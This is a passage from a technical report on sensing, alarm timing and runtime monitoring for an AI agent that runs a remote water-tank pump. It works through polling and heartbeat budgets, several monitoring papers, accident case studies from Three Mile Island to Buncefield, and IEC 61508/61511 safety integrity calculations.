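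Gauge errors also leave less time to respond. A gauge that reads half a metre low delays the alarm by 4.2 minutes, enough to cause an overflow. Dearden (2022), in *Specifying SIF Response Time*, a briefing note on automatic safety functions, subtracts the delay caused by trip-setting errors from the time available. The sensor, the logic and the valve or pump must together respond in the time that remains, even after years of fouling have slowed them. A common rule of thumb, which Dearden calls somewhat arbitrary, limits the response to half the process safety time. For the tank, this rule would allow 8.3 minutes for the response and require readings about every 2 minutes. A pump switch probably won't slow down much with age, so a remote site needs its margin mainly for lost messages.

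In a well-instrumented plant, most of the response time may be set aside for the valve, because valves move slowly. A standard specification at Kenexis allows a safety function 10 seconds, with one for the sensor, one for the logic and eight for the valve. In the tank, by contrast, waiting for data takes 10 of the 14 minutes, so a faster pump switch would barely help.

Three minutes is also optimistic if a person makes the decision. The UK's Process Safety Leadership Group, in *Safety and environmental standards for fuel storage sites* (2009), divides an operator's response into observing, diagnosing, planning and acting, all of which must fit into the available time. It advises designers to allow for operators who are new or have never dealt with this alarm, and to be cautious about relying on an alarm if the operator may have to consult a supervisor. If a program stops the pump without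 waiting for anyone, the worst case falls to about 11 minutes, and the pump still stops in time after one lost message, with less than a minute to spare.

The same calculation applies to checks on the gauge itself. *The Importance of Time*, a blog post by the chip maker Analog Devices, cites the rule in IEC 61508 that the interval between self-tests plus the time to act must be less than the process safety time. At 5-minute intervals, the ten identical readings that reveal a frozen gauge take 45 minutes to collect, which is too slow to prevent an overflow.

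### Lower alarms and extra readings

If data cannot arrive more often, a designer can set the alarm at a lower level. The Process Safety Leadership Group gives the example of a fuel tank 20 metres high that fills at up to 1,200 cubic metres an hour. An automatic cut-off needs two minutes, in which the level rises 0.08 metres, so the group puts the cut-off 0.08 metres below the top. It allows five minutes for the alarm, so it puts the alarm another 0.2 metres lower. In the water tank, the level rises 2.28 metres during a 19-minute response. An alarm at 7.72 metres would therefore leave enough time even if one message were lost, but it would reduce usable storage by 14 cubic metres.

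Changing how the monitor confirms a high reading may take even fewer resources. If the link works in both directions, the monitor can request an extra reading a minute later instead of waiting for the next scheduled one.

| Scheduled readings | Confirmation | Readings per day | Worst case | Worst case with one scheduled reading lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every 10 minutes | Next scheduled reading | 144 | 24 min | 34 min |
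| Every 10 minutes | Extra reading after 1 minute | 144 | 15 min | 25 min |
| Every 5 minutes | Next scheduled reading | 288 | 14 min | 19 min |
| Every 5 minutes | Extra reading after 1 minute | 288 | 10 min | 15 min |
| Every 2 minutes | Next scheduled reading | 720 | 8 min | 10 min |

With extra readings on request, a 10-minute schedule is nearly as fast as an ordinary 5-minute one. Only the schedules in the last two rows keep the tank safe after a lost message.

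### Reporting on change, and what silence means

With fixed polling, a supervisor collects readings on a timetable. Most of the readings show no change in the tank's level, but each one also tests the link. Alternatively, the gauge can measure every few seconds but send a value only when the level has changed by a set amount, such as 0.2 metres. At the fastest rise, it would send a message every 100 seconds, and the worst-case response would take a little over 7 minutes. When the level is steady, the gauge would send almost nothing.

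A lack of new data could mean a steady level, a dead battery, a broken link or a frozen gauge. MQTT, a messaging system common in industry, does not distinguish between these on its own. According to the software company Cirrus Link, it doesn't ensure that the data a receiver holds are current or valid. A screen may therefore keep showing the last value it received.

The usual remedy is a heartbeat, a short message that a device sends at regular intervals even when it has nothing to report. Sparkplug, an Eclipse Foundation specification built on MQTT, combines report-on-change with "birth" and "death" certificates, which announce that a device has connected or disconnected. Because a device that has lost its link can't announce this itself, it leaves the death certificate with the message server when it connects, and the server publishes it if the connection fails, as a contributor to the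 Sparkplug mailing list explains in *NDEATH usage for a none-persistent connected device*. ProcessOnline's *The MQTT protocol* describes the trigger as a timer that expires when the device has been silent for too long.

That timer has to fit into the time budget too. Suppose the tank sends a heartbeat every 5 minutes, and the monitor raises an alarm after two are missing. If the link fails just after a heartbeat, detection takes 10 minutes and the response another 4. The gauge may not have reported the last 0.2 metres of rise, so the water could have been at 8.19 metres when the link failed, 15.1 minutes from overflowing. The monitor can therefore wait for two missing heartbeats but not three. This assumes that the command to stop the pump can still get through. If the command needs the same link, it can't, and the pump needs its own rule for what to do when the link is down.

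A heartbeat shows only that the transmitter is running. If a gauge freezes, the transmitter keeps sending heartbeats but reports no changes. The lack of the usual small variations in the readings might reveal the fault, but report-on-change leaves out small variations even when the gauge works. Each heartbeat should therefore include a fresh, unfiltered reading and the time it was measured.

### Reading more often near the limit

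A monitor can save readings by working out how soon the next one could matter. From any level below 8 metres, it can wait for the time the water needs to reach 8 metres at the fastest rise, plus the usual 5 minutes:

longest wait = (8 − last reading) ÷ 0.12 + 5 minutes.

At 7 metres this is about 13 minutes, and at 5 metres it is 30. A tank that stays near 5 metres needs 48 readings a day instead of 288, with the same worst-case alarm time. However, each reading matters more. If the reading due after 30 minutes is missing, the water could already be at 8.6 metres, so the monitor has to treat that as the current level and request another reading immediately. The schedule also relies on the maximum inflow being correct. If a storm can add water that the designer didn't account for, the long waits become dangerous, while a fixed 5-minute schedule loses only part of its safety margin.

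A sensor's position can matter more than how often it reports. A float switch at 8 metres that sends a message as soon as it trips removes both waits, so only the 4 minutes needed to decide and act remain. The same switch at 9 metres would leave 8.3 minutes before an overflow, enough for a prompt response.

When the budget for measurements is limited, frequent visits seem to matter more than measuring many points on each visit. *Two-stage monitoring design and budgeted condition-based maintenance for LED lighting systems* (2026) compares inspection plans with a fixed budget, where measuring more points per visit means fewer visits. In plans with many points, the gap between visits grew to 9 or 12 months. The best plans first made visits frequent enough, then spent what was left on extra points. Lights fade slowly, but the case for frequent measurement is stronger when a machine must be stopped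 in time, because even a thorough measurement can't prevent an overflow that has already happened.

### Choosing which sensor to ask

A large site may have many sensors and a link that can carry only one reading at a time. Udupa and Fu (2026), in *Information-Driven Active Perception for k-step Predictive Safety Monitoring*, trained a monitor to choose the most useful sensor to query. Their simulated robot carries a chemical between two laboratories on a map of 45 locations, while two obstacles wander about. The run fails if the robot collides with an obstacle or reaches the laboratories in the wrong order. The monitor cannot see the robot, but at each step it can query one of ten proximity sensors, or none to save resources. Each sensor covers a few locations and misses what is there 15% of the time.

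The monitor tries to reduce its uncertainty about one question: will the run fail within the next k steps? Udupa and Fu measure this uncertainty as entropy, which for a failure probability p is

−p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p).

The entropy of the monitor's estimate of whether the robot is safe is 1 bit when the probability p of safety is 50%, and falls towards zero as p approaches 0% or 100%. A query that locates the robot precisely does not reduce this entropy if the robot is safe everywhere it might be. The monitor is a neural network with a memory of earlier answers, and training rewards it for low entropy and low query costs.

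Udupa and Fu score the forecasts by the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome, so lower scores are better. Always forecasting 50% would score 0.25.

| Steps ahead | Random queries | Trained monitor | Perfect information |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.179 | 0.056 | 0.015 |
| 5 | 0.193 | 0.094 | 0.058 |
| 15 | 0.201 | 0.140 | 0.112 |

The trained monitor closed 69% to 75% of the gap between random queries and perfect information, and its query cost was 12% to 15% lower than that of random querying. With a heavier penalty on queries, its query cost was about 73% lower and it still forecast better. However, random querying is a weak baseline. An engineer would more likely query the sensors in rotation, or query the one nearest the robot's last known position, and Udupa and Fu tested neither.

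Entropy is also a questionable goal for a safety monitor because it is equally low when failure is very unlikely and when it is very likely. A 1% chance of failure has the same entropy as a 99% chance, about 0.08 bits, so a monitor that aims to reduce entropy would gain little by investigating it. For a tank that must not overflow, 1% may be far too high. The method also requires the probability of each movement of the robot and the obstacles. Skurka, Junges and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Robust Markov Models for Safe Runtime Monitoring*, say that a key challenge is obtaining a model that is accurate enough. They learn a range for each probability from simulation runs, and their monitor reports the highest risk consistent with those ranges. A monitor that chooses its own queries could use the same precaution.

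### Sampling less without more false alarms

Lubenia and Banerjee (2026) give an algorithm for detecting a change in a machine's behaviour quickly while keeping false alarms rare. At each step, it selects a good sensor, a cheaper one or none (*Robust Quickest Change Detection with Cost-Efficient Experiment Design and Unknown Post-Change Model*).

The algorithm keeps a running score. After each reading, it adds the logarithm of how many times more likely that reading would be after a change than before one. It raises the alarm when the score reaches a threshold. When the score falls below zero, the algorithm switches to cheaper sensors, then stops measuring for a while, then returns to the best sensor with the score reset to zero. These pauses can only postpone a false alarm, so the false-alarm guarantee for a monitor that always uses the best sensor still holds. If the threshold is the natural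 logarithm of 1,000, or about 6.9, the average time to a false alarm is at least 1,000 steps.

In one simulated run with a change at step 50, the algorithm used the best of three sensors 6 times before the change. A conventional monitor used it 49 times and detected the change after a comparable delay. Lubenia and Banerjee also prove that their algorithm's worst-case average delay approaches the best possible as false alarms become very rare. That delay is roughly

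threshold ÷ information per reading,

where a shift of s standard deviations gives s²/2 units of information. A shift of one standard deviation therefore takes about 14 readings to detect, or 70 minutes at the tank's usual interval. Making false alarms much rarer costs surprisingly little. One per 1,000 readings is one every three and a half days in the tank, and reducing that to one a year raises the delay only from 14 readings to 23. Overflow is easier to detect than a subtle fault, because the fastest rise between two readings is 12 times the gauge's standard error.

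The proof leaves out any delay that stays fixed as false alarms become rarer, but such a delay can still make an alarm miss its deadline. By the paper's formula, the settings in the simulated run let the algorithm go up to 32 steps before it returns to its best sensor, which would be 160 minutes in the tank. The method suits slow faults such as a wearing pump, but to catch an overflow in time, the algorithm would have to return to that sensor much sooner.

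Monitors that choose where to look can also neglect a sensor. In *FAST*, Liu, Guo and colleagues (2026) present a method that picks a few locations to measure at each step, and test it in simulations and a wildfire case study. They note that concentrating on suspicious places speeds up detection but can miss a local change elsewhere. *Change detection with adaptive sampling for binary responses* (2025) reduces this risk by giving every production line a minimum chance of inspection at each step. That helps on average, but a line that stays at a 10% minimum still has a 12% chance of going 20 steps without a check. A fixed maximum gap between checks is safer when there is a deadline, and it need not be inefficient. The review *Multi-stream Quickest Change Detection* (2026) describes conditions under which rotating through the sensors is close to optimal when false alarms are rare.

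*Runtime Monitoring of Supermartingale Certificates* (Giacobbe, Henzinger and colleagues, 2026) limits the chance that a monitor ever raises a false alarm, however long it runs. A guarantee on the average time between false alarms is weaker, because false alarms still come eventually. The paper's monitor checks a certificate, a quantity that should fall on average if the machine behaves as its designers assumed. The monitor starts with one unit of imaginary money, bets that the quantity will fall too little or rise, and raises an alarm if it reaches 20 units. If the designers were right, no betting strategy makes money on average, and the chance of ever raising a false alarm is at most 1 in 20. The paper's general definition lets a monitor choose when to sample next, but the method with this guarantee samples at fixed intervals.

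All the tests were simulations, and detection was slow. In a model of a building that lost 8% of its heating, the best version detected the problem in all 50 runs, after a median of 3,043 observations, or about 11 days at one reading every 5 minutes. In a model of water tanks with occasional bursts, it detected the more frequent bursts in 34 of 50 runs, after a median of 28,507 observations, or about 99 days at the same rate. It did not detect the less frequent bursts in any run. A monitor like this could show that the assumptions behind a time budget no longer hold, but a separate alarm has to stop the pump.

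## What happened when operators or automatic controls relied on wrong or missing readings?

Investigators have documented accidents in which an alarm came in time but didn't prevent the accident, because the reading behind it was wrong or because the people who received it explained it away. People made the decisions in most of the cases below, but an AI agent in their place would have worked from the same readings.

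### Three Mile Island, 1979: a lamp that showed a command

At 4 a.m. on 28 March 1979, pumps feeding water to a reactor's steam generators stopped at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. Pressure in the reactor's cooling system rose and a relief valve opened, as designed. It should have closed again 13 seconds into the accident, but it stuck open. According to the Kemeny Commission's *Report Of The President's Commission On The Accident At Three Mile Island*, the indicator light in the control room showed only that the valve had received the signal to close.

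The operators assumed the valve was shut, and it kept draining the reactor's cooling water for 2 hours and 22 minutes. In the first 100 minutes, about 32,000 gallons (120 cubic metres) escaped, more than a third of what the cooling system held. Some of it left through a drain line that the operators had opened because they thought the system had too much water.

They thought so because of a correct reading from the level gauge on the pressurizer, a tank of water and steam that keeps the cooling system under pressure. Operators used this gauge to judge how much water the whole system contained. As the reactor lost pressure, steam bubbles formed around the fuel and pushed water into the pressurizer, so the level rose while the reactor was emptying. In terms of the rank test, the state had gained a new unknown, the volume of steam outside the pressurizer, and the level gauge alone couldn't separate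 it from the volume of water. Because their training had warned them against filling the system completely, they cut the emergency water injection from 1,000 gallons a minute to less than 100. The commission concluded that the core would have escaped damage if the operators had left the injection alone, even with the valve stuck open.

Other readings pointed to the open valve. The drain pipe below it reached 285°F (141°C), and an emergency procedure listed 200°F as a sign that the valve was open. But a slow leak had kept that pipe at around 198°F for some time before the accident, and the shift supervisor attributed the extra heat to the valve's brief, normal opening. At 4:11 a.m., an alarm signaled high water in the reactor building's sump. By then it was one of more than 100 alarms, and the printer that recorded them fell more than an hour and a half behind.

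The Three Mile Island accident ruptured the cladding on about 90% of the fuel rods and cost between $1 billion and $1.86 billion, assuming the owners could repair the plant. Thomas Pigford, a member of the Kemeny Commission, wrote in a supplement to its report that mental stress was the only serious health effect. He also disputed the commission's finding that several instruments went off their scales and deprived operators of important information. He wrote that the instruments' range was adequate, but the control room had displayed only part of it. A monitor lacks the readings in either case, but changing a display costs much less than changing a sensor inside a reactor.

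### Texas City, 2005: a level that fell as the tower filled

On 23 March 2005, operators at BP's refinery in Texas City were restarting a 52-metre-tall distillation tower. Its level transmitter covered only a short span near the bottom. Liquid flowed in for more than three hours while the outlet valve was shut. The US Chemical Safety and Hazard Investigation Board's *BP Texas City Final Investigation Report* (2007) compares the readings with the levels investigators later calculated.

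| Time | Transmitter reading | Level this implied | Actual level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11:16 a.m. | 93% | 2.64 m | 20 m |
| 11:50 a.m. | 88% | 2.6 m | 30 m |
| 12:42 p.m. | 80% | 2.4 m | 43 m |
| 1:04 p.m. | 78% | 2.4 m | 48 m |

The transmitter measured how strongly the liquid lifted a body hung in it. Once the body was submerged, the reading depended only on the liquid's density. Heating lowered the density, so the reading fell as the tower filled. Tests after the accident showed that the submerged transmitter would read 78% in liquid as hot as that at the tower's base, which matches what the operator saw. The transmitter's calibration data sheet dated from 1975, when the tower had served a different process.

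The operator at the control board thought the falling level on the gauge was normal for a tower that was warming up. Two other devices might have revealed the gauge's error, but both were out of order. The sight glass, through which staff could have seen the liquid, had been too dirty to read for years. A separate high-level alarm had worn and misaligned parts and didn't sound, which the operator took as further evidence that the level was safe.

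The flow readings could have revealed that the tower was filling. At 10:10 a.m. the control system showed 20,000 barrels a day entering the tower and 4,100 leaving. Almost nothing was actually leaving, but even the false outflow reading implied that about 660 barrels were accumulating every hour. The two flows appeared on different screens, the system did not calculate the difference, and the written procedure did not require the operator to calculate it.

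When the crew did act, they wrongly attributed the high pressure in the tower to overheating and reduced the furnace fuel at 12:42 p.m. They also began to open the outlet, and liquid finally started to leave at 12:59. But this hot liquid passed through a heat exchanger that warmed the incoming feed. The contents of the tower expanded and spilled over the top at 1:14, nearly three and a half hours after the start-up had resumed. Flammable liquid shot out of a vent stack, and the vapour exploded at about 1:20, killing 15 people and injuring 180.

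The CSB blamed organisational failures at every level of BP, including budget cuts and a decision to start the unit after staff had reported faulty instruments. Operators had probably worked 12-hour shifts for 29 or more days in a row. An AI agent would not have been tired, but it would have depended on the same neglected transmitter. It might also have learned the operator's mistake from past start-ups. The operator could not recall a start-up with the level as low as the required 50%, and most of the previous 19 had departed from the procedure. Software trained on those records would probably have treated a slowly falling reading of 97% as a sign of a good start-up.

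### Buncefield, 2005: a stuck gauge and a disabled switch

On the night of 10 December 2005, a pipeline was filling Tank 912 with petrol at the Buncefield fuel depot, north of London. The tank was much like the one in this report's example but larger, and could hold 6 million litres. *Buncefield*, by the COMAH Competent Authority, the British regulators for major accident hazards, says the level reading stopped rising at 3:05 a.m. while the tank went on filling. Three alarms were set at successive heights, but none could sound because they all took their level from the stuck gauge.

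An independent switch higher up should have shut the pipeline's valves. Its test lever had to be padlocked in the working position after each test. The contractor that installed the switch seems to have thought the padlock was there to stop tampering, and did not fit it. A periodic test, meant to find hidden failures, could therefore leave the switch disabled.

The control room supervisors relied on alarms to tell them when to act, so they had no reason to intervene when none sounded. Their one screen could fully show only one tank at a time, and the window for tank 912 was at or near the back of a stack of four others. They also had no direct reading of the flow in that pipeline, which another site controlled. Shortly before the explosion the flow rose from 550 to 900 cubic metres an hour without their knowledge.

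Petrol began to overflow at 5:37 a.m., 2 hours and 32 minutes after the gauge stuck. If all of the flow went into tank 912, at 550 cubic metres an hour, the tank took in nearly 1,400 cubic metres in that time, almost a quarter of its capacity, while the display didn't change. An alarm for a level that stays constant for 45 minutes during a delivery would have sounded at 3:50, leaving 107 minutes to telephone the other site and stop the flow.

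The gauging software may already have had something similar. The Competent Authority says later versions could raise an alarm when the level did not match the filling data. The European Commission's Joint Research Centre says the installed system had a function that compared the intended movement of liquid in a tank with the actual movement, but staff had apparently not set it up correctly for tank 912. The accounts differ on what the depot had, but neither suggests the check needed another sensor in the tank.

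The vapour spread about 360 metres across and exploded just after 6:01. More than 40 people were injured, but nobody died, partly because it was early on a Sunday. The investigators found that the gauge had stuck 14 times since the end of August. Supervisors sometimes freed it by raising it to the top and letting it settle again, and they did not always record the fault. The unreliable gauge and the disabled switch each made the depot more dependent on the other device, but management had not looked at the two together.

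### San Bruno, 2010: lost power read as low pressure

On 9 September 2010, Pacific Gas and Electric (PG&E) was working on a backup power supply at a gas terminal in Milpitas, California. At 5:21 p.m., a short circuit cut the power to devices that measured pipeline pressure, according to the state's utility regulator, the CPUC. The US National Transportation Safety Board's *Preliminary Report* (2010) says the supply fell from 24 volts to about 7 or less. The control system then received signals that indicated low pressure, although the gas pressure had not fallen.

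The regulating valves then opened automatically, and the pressure rose. The CPUC's *Description of the September 9, 2010, San Bruno Gas Transmission Pipe Rupture* explains that a valve was designed to open fully when it lost its signal, and that another valve, which needed no electronic input, then limited the pressure. There was some reason to design a valve to open, because three pipelines from Milpitas carried all the gas for San Francisco and a valve that closed on every electrical fault could cut off the city, but it is a poor choice for a pipe that can't withstand the pressure.

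The pipeline ruptured in San Bruno at 6:11 p.m., about 50 minutes after the short circuit and 39 miles from it. The NTSB's *Pacific Gas and Electric Company Natural Gas Transmission Pipeline Rupture and Fire* (2011) describes a crater 72 feet long and 26 feet wide. The fire killed eight people and destroyed 38 homes. In the NTSB's finding of probable cause, the false readings only triggered the rupture. A sound pipe would probably have held, but this one had a badly welded section, installed in 1956, with a visible flaw that grew over the decades and that PG&E's inspection programme failed to find.

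The same error would be dangerous in the example tank. If the level gauge lost power and the controller read the missing signal as 0 metres, an AI agent would run the pump at full power to fill a tank that appeared empty, and would keep running it as the water overflowed. To prevent this, many industrial sensors send a current of 4 milliamps for their lowest valid reading, so a current of 0 can only mean a fault. This works only if the controller treats an impossible value as missing instead of rounding it up to the nearest valid number.

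### Marshall, 2010: seventeen hours of correct alarms

A crude-oil pipeline owned by the Canadian company Enbridge ruptured in Marshall, Michigan, at 5:58 p.m. on 25 July 2010, in the last minute of a planned shutdown. According to the NTSB, alarms for abnormal pressure appeared in the Edmonton control room almost at once. Within minutes, a leak-detection program, which compares the oil entering a pipeline with the oil leaving it, reported a large imbalance.

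A control room analyst concluded that the alarm had been caused by column separation, a condition in which pockets of vapour form in a pipeline that isn't completely full. These pockets also upset the leak calculation. The alarm then cleared because the pumps had stopped and there was no flow left to compare, but this reassured the operators.

The next shift restarted the line at 4:04 a.m. Company procedure required operators to shut it down if they couldn't refill the column within 10 minutes. They kept pumping, and a shift leader, using a draft procedure that allowed more time, estimated that the line would fill in about 20 minutes. Oil was entering at about 396,000 gallons an hour, but after nearly an hour the far end had received only 71,062 gallons, and the pressure downstream of the Marshall pumps had never exceeded 3 pounds per square inch.

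The 20-minute estimate was a good test of the column separation theory. When the theory failed that test, the staff kept it and concluded that the separation was severe. The missing volume did not rule this out. If oil had entered at that rate for the whole hour, the missing 325,000 gallons would have filled less than two miles of empty 30-inch pipe, on a line 293 miles long. But the land around Marshall was fairly flat, and column separation usually occurs where the elevation changes. The analyst called the alarm false because the leak program was unreliable during column separation, but this assumed that the column had separated, which was still in dispute.

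At 7:20 a.m., Enbridge's operators started the pipeline again and pumped for another half hour. "Something about this feels wrong," the operator told a colleague after shutting it down. An operator on the next shift looked through the data and noticed the previous evening's large pressure drop, but a supervisor still allowed a third start. At 11:17 a.m., more than 17 hours after the rupture, a gas company worker called to report oil on the ground. Enbridge began closing valves within five minutes. Residents had been reporting a smell to the local emergency number since 9:25 the previous evening, but firefighters had not found the source.

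The line released about 843,444 gallons (3,200 cubic metres), 81% of which the staff pumped into it during the two restarts. If they had left the line shut, the spill would probably have been closer to 160,000 gallons. Nobody died, but about 320 people reported symptoms, and the cleanup had cost more than $767 million by the time of the NTSB's report. The NTSB attributed the rupture to cracks in corroded pipe and the long delay to poorly trained control room staff.

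It is easy to be too hard on them. Inside Climate News' *Enbridge Restarted Ruptured Oil Pipeline —Twice* quotes Richard Kuprewicz, a pipeline safety expert, who says that 99 in 100 such alarms are false. The line had also had three column separations in the previous year. (His figure is the share of alarms that are false, which is different from a false-alarm rate, the share of safe readings or runs that set off an alarm.) On that basis the first alarm indicated a 1% chance of a leak, and doubting it was reasonable. The failed restart should have changed the odds. Suppose, purely for illustration, that an hour of pumping without pressure follows 90% of ruptures and 3% of column separations. The chance of a rupture is then

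(0.01 × 0.90) ÷ (0.01 × 0.90 + 0.99 × 0.03) = 23%.

Column separation would still have been the more likely explanation, but a 23% chance that the oil pipeline had ruptured would have been far too high for a second restart. The staff argued about which explanation was right, when they only needed to estimate how likely a rupture was. A program could make that calculation every time if someone gave it sensible figures.

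### A robotaxi and a grid that lost its view

In October 2023 a human-driven car in San Francisco struck a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi braked, hit her and stopped with her underneath. Its software misclassified the collision as a side impact and, as designed for such cases, tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet (6 metres). The error lasted only seconds and left her seriously injured. Cruise recalled its fleet to change the software so that a car would stay still after a similar collision.

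The taxi pulled over as a safety measure, and the valve at San Bruno responded to a lost signal as its designers had specified. Both cases show that a fallback needs reliable information about the machine's state, at least if it involves moving anything. An overseer would have had almost no time to correct the taxi, whereas the control room operators at Marshall had all night to act.

In a milder case in Poland in December 2025, grid operators lost communication with about 30 wind and solar sites after a cyberattack and could no longer monitor or control them remotely. The sites kept generating electricity. Unlike the supervisors at Buncefield, the operators knew their readings were missing.

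### Types of failure

At Three Mile Island, Texas City and Marshall, control-room readings contradicted what the operators believed. Routinely comparing readings from the existing sensors would have helped, and more sensors might have helped too. The last column of the table lists evidence that could have exposed each error.

| Type of failure | Case | What the operators or controls relied on | What was true | Evidence against it |
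|---|---|---|---|---|
| Command taken for state | Three Mile Island | A lamp showing the signal to close a valve | The valve was open | Heat in the pipe below the valve |
| Stuck reading | Buncefield | A constant tank level | The tank was filling | A delivery in progress |
| Absence read as a value | San Bruno | Signals indicating low pressure | The sensors had lost power | The sensors' supply voltage |
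| True alarm dismissed | Marshall | A theory that vapour had caused the leak alarms | The pipeline had ruptured | An hour of pumping without pressure |
| Wrong interpretation | Three Mile Island | A high pressurizer level, taken to mean a full system | The reactor was losing water | Falling pressure at constant temperature |
| Wrong interpretation | Cruise | A collision classified as a side impact | A person was under the car | The sequence of events before the impact |
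| Reading beyond the instrument's range | Texas City | A level of about 2.4 m, falling | The level was 48 m | Far more liquid entering than leaving |

Unlike a human operator, an AI agent can compare hundreds of readings every second and doesn't get tired after a long run of false alarms. But a designer who trains it to ignore alarms that were usually false may repeat the reasoning at Marshall, and an agent that receives only the lamp's signal can't tell that the valve is open.

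### What accident records leave out

Most of these accidents happened before anyone put an AI agent in charge of machinery. They are good evidence of how instruments, displays and alarms fail, but weaker evidence of how often those failures would mislead an agent. Some of the faults may also be rarer now, because regulators tightened their rules after several of the accidents.

Official investigators mostly study events that caused serious harm, so they can miss the same failures when no harm results. In September 1977 a relief valve of the kind that later failed at Three Mile Island stuck open at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio, and operators interfered with the emergency injection after watching the pressurizer level rise. The reactor was at only 9% power, and someone closed a backup valve after about 20 minutes. The manufacturer and the regulator both investigated, but neither told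 other plants what operators should do, and the Three Mile Island accident followed 18 months later. At Texas City the vent stack had released flammable material in eight earlier serious incidents that the refinery's owners did not investigate. At Buncefield the operations manager did not know how often the gauge stuck, because staff had not entered those 14 failures in the defects log. Others may not learn even from a well-publicized disaster. In a 2025 review of Texas City, the CSB connected it with a later fatal fire at the BP-Husky refinery in Toledo, Ohio.

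Correct decisions are even less likely to be documented, because investigators rarely write a long report about an operator who rightly dismissed a leak alarm. Published reports therefore can't be used to estimate what share of dismissed alarms were real or how often a suspicious gauge was accurate, and a designer needs both figures to set an alarm threshold. The reports also make the warning signs look clearer than they were, because an investigator who knows the outcome can pick out the few alarms that mattered.

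Investigators also depend on telemetry to reconstruct what happened. Much of the detailed record of Three Mile Island comes from a recorder that the regulator did not require, which the manufacturer had installed temporarily for the plant's start-up and never removed. A remote site with a single gauge would leave investigators very little data. If an AI agent there overfilled a tank because the gauge had frozen, the stored data might show a steady level and a series of sensible commands.

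Much of the published evidence on industrial AI agents comes from the companies that sell or operate them. These companies have much more reason to report energy savings and long periods without intervention than cases where an agent acted on a bad sensor reading and an operator caught it in time. A lack of published accidents is therefore weak evidence that such agents handle bad readings well.

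## What do functional safety standards require of sensors and monitors?

The Buncefield tank had a gauge, three alarms and an independent switch, and none of them prevented the overflow. Functional safety is the branch of engineering that studies how far people can rely on such equipment. Its general standard is IEC 61508, and industries such as chemicals and oil refining use their own version, IEC 61511. Engineers wrote both for conventional equipment, but an AI agent's monitor consists largely of sensors, logic and switches, so most of the rules apply to it too.

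### From a hazard to a safety function

Under IEC 61508, designers should first make the machine inherently safer, then add protective devices, and only then rely on information for users (ISO/IEC, *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems*, 2024). In the example tank, a smaller pump would be inherently safer. A safety function is a protective measure against one specific hazardous event, such as a device that stops the pump when the water reaches 8 metres.

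The Bureau of Indian Standards' *Functional safety* (2009), which reprints the first edition of IEC 61511, describes how a plant goes from identifying a hazard to specifying such a device. A team lists the hazardous events, including those during start-up and maintenance, and estimates the likelihood and consequences of each. It then decides how much to reduce each risk and which safeguards to use. Every safety function must have a written specification of its safe state, trip point, proof-test interval, highest acceptable rate of false trips, and response time, which must fit within the process safety time. The specification must also cover what the equipment does when it detects its own fault and how long a repair takes, including travel, which could be most of the repair time for an unstaffed tank.

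The specification also sets a safety integrity level (SIL), which limits how often the function may fail when something calls on it to act.

| Level | Average probability of failure on demand | Risk reduction |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 0.01 to 0.1 | 10 to 100 times |
| SIL 2 | 0.001 to 0.01 | 100 to 1,000 times |
| SIL 3 | 0.0001 to 0.001 | 1,000 to 10,000 times |
| SIL 4 | 0.00001 to 0.0001 | 10,000 to 100,000 times |

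To determine the required SIL, the tank's owner needs to know how often the ordinary controls would cause an overflow. IEC 61511 does not let designers assume that an ordinary control system fails dangerously less often than once in 100,000 hours, or about 11 years. Kenexis points out that claiming a lower rate in effect claims SIL 1 for the controller. Suppose the AI agent and its pump controls together fail dangerously once in 100,000 hours, and the owner accepts one overflow in 1,000 years. The safety function must then reduce the risk by a factor of about 88, which is near the top of SIL 1. If the owner accepts only one overflow in 10,000 years, the factor is about 880 and the function needs SIL 2.

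The plant then needs evidence about two kinds of failure. Random hardware failures, such as a broken wire, happen at unpredictable times, and engineers estimate their probability from failure records. Systematic failures come from mistakes in design, procedures or documents, such as the 1975 calibration sheet at Texas City, and recur until somebody corrects the mistake. The standards address systematic failures mostly through written requirements, reviews, tests against each requirement and independent assessment. IEC 61511 states that engineers can judge many systematic causes only qualitatively, so a SIL calculation covers only part of the risk.

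### How often will one sensor fail when needed?

For a single sensor, a short formula gives a good approximation:

average probability of failure on demand = rate of undetected dangerous failures × proof-test interval ÷ 2.

The division by 2 reflects the average time a failure stays hidden. A sensor may fail the day after a proof test or the day before the next one, so on average the fault goes undetected for half the interval. Lundteigen and Rausand illustrate this in *PFD formulas in IEC 61508*.

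Take a level sensor with 5 dangerous failures per million hours and a proof test every year, or 8,760 hours. Without self-tests, all of these failures stay hidden until the proof test, and the result is

0.000005 × 8,760 ÷ 2 = 0.022,

or about one failure in 46 demands. This is in the SIL 1 band. If automatic self-tests detect 90% of the dangerous failures (a diagnostic coverage of 90%), only 0.5 per million hours stay hidden. The probability falls to 0.0022, which is in the SIL 2 band. A monthly proof test without self-tests would do slightly better, at 0.0018, but somebody would have to visit the tank twelve times a year.

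The improvement from self-tests depends on what happens after they find a fault. The tank is safe if the pump stops, but it has no protection if the pump keeps running until an engineer arrives. In that case, a two-week wait for repairs raises the probability to about 0.004, and a three-month wait raises it to about 0.013, which is back in SIL 1.

Coverage of 90% may also be optimistic. The 61508 Association's *SIL Calculations* (2024), a worked guide from an industry group, uses data for a pressure transmitter whose self-tests detect only 62% of dangerous failures. Failures in level sensors seem especially hard for self-tests to detect. In *Common Cause Failures in Safety Instrumented Systems*, Hauge, Hoem and colleagues (2015) reviewed about 12,000 maintenance notifications from six oil and gas installations. Among 346 level transmitters, they found 54 dangerous failures that self-tests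 had missed. In 41 of these, the transmitter gave a wrong or erratic measurement, while only 7 involved a frozen reading, no reading or a failure to respond. A self-test can check a transmitter's electronics, but it usually has no independent measurement of the liquid level to compare with the transmitter's reading.

Proof tests miss faults too. In the 61508 Association's example, a technician tests a shut-off valve by closing it, timing it and inspecting it. The test finds 85% of the valve's dangerous failures but misses the 15% in which the closed valve leaks internally. Such faults remain until the equipment is restored to as-new condition. For the example's complete safety function, which has three transmitters, logic and two valves, allowing for imperfect proof tests cut the calculated risk reduction factor from 717 to 295.

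A SIL applies to the whole safety function, and the sensor may not be its weakest part. In the same example, before these corrections, the valves account for about 81% of the probability of failure. In the tank example, if the contactor, the switch that cuts power to the pump, has 2 undetected dangerous failures per million hours, it adds 0.0088 to the sensor's 0.0022 probability of failure. The total is 0.011, so the function falls just short of SIL 2 even though its sensor qualifies.

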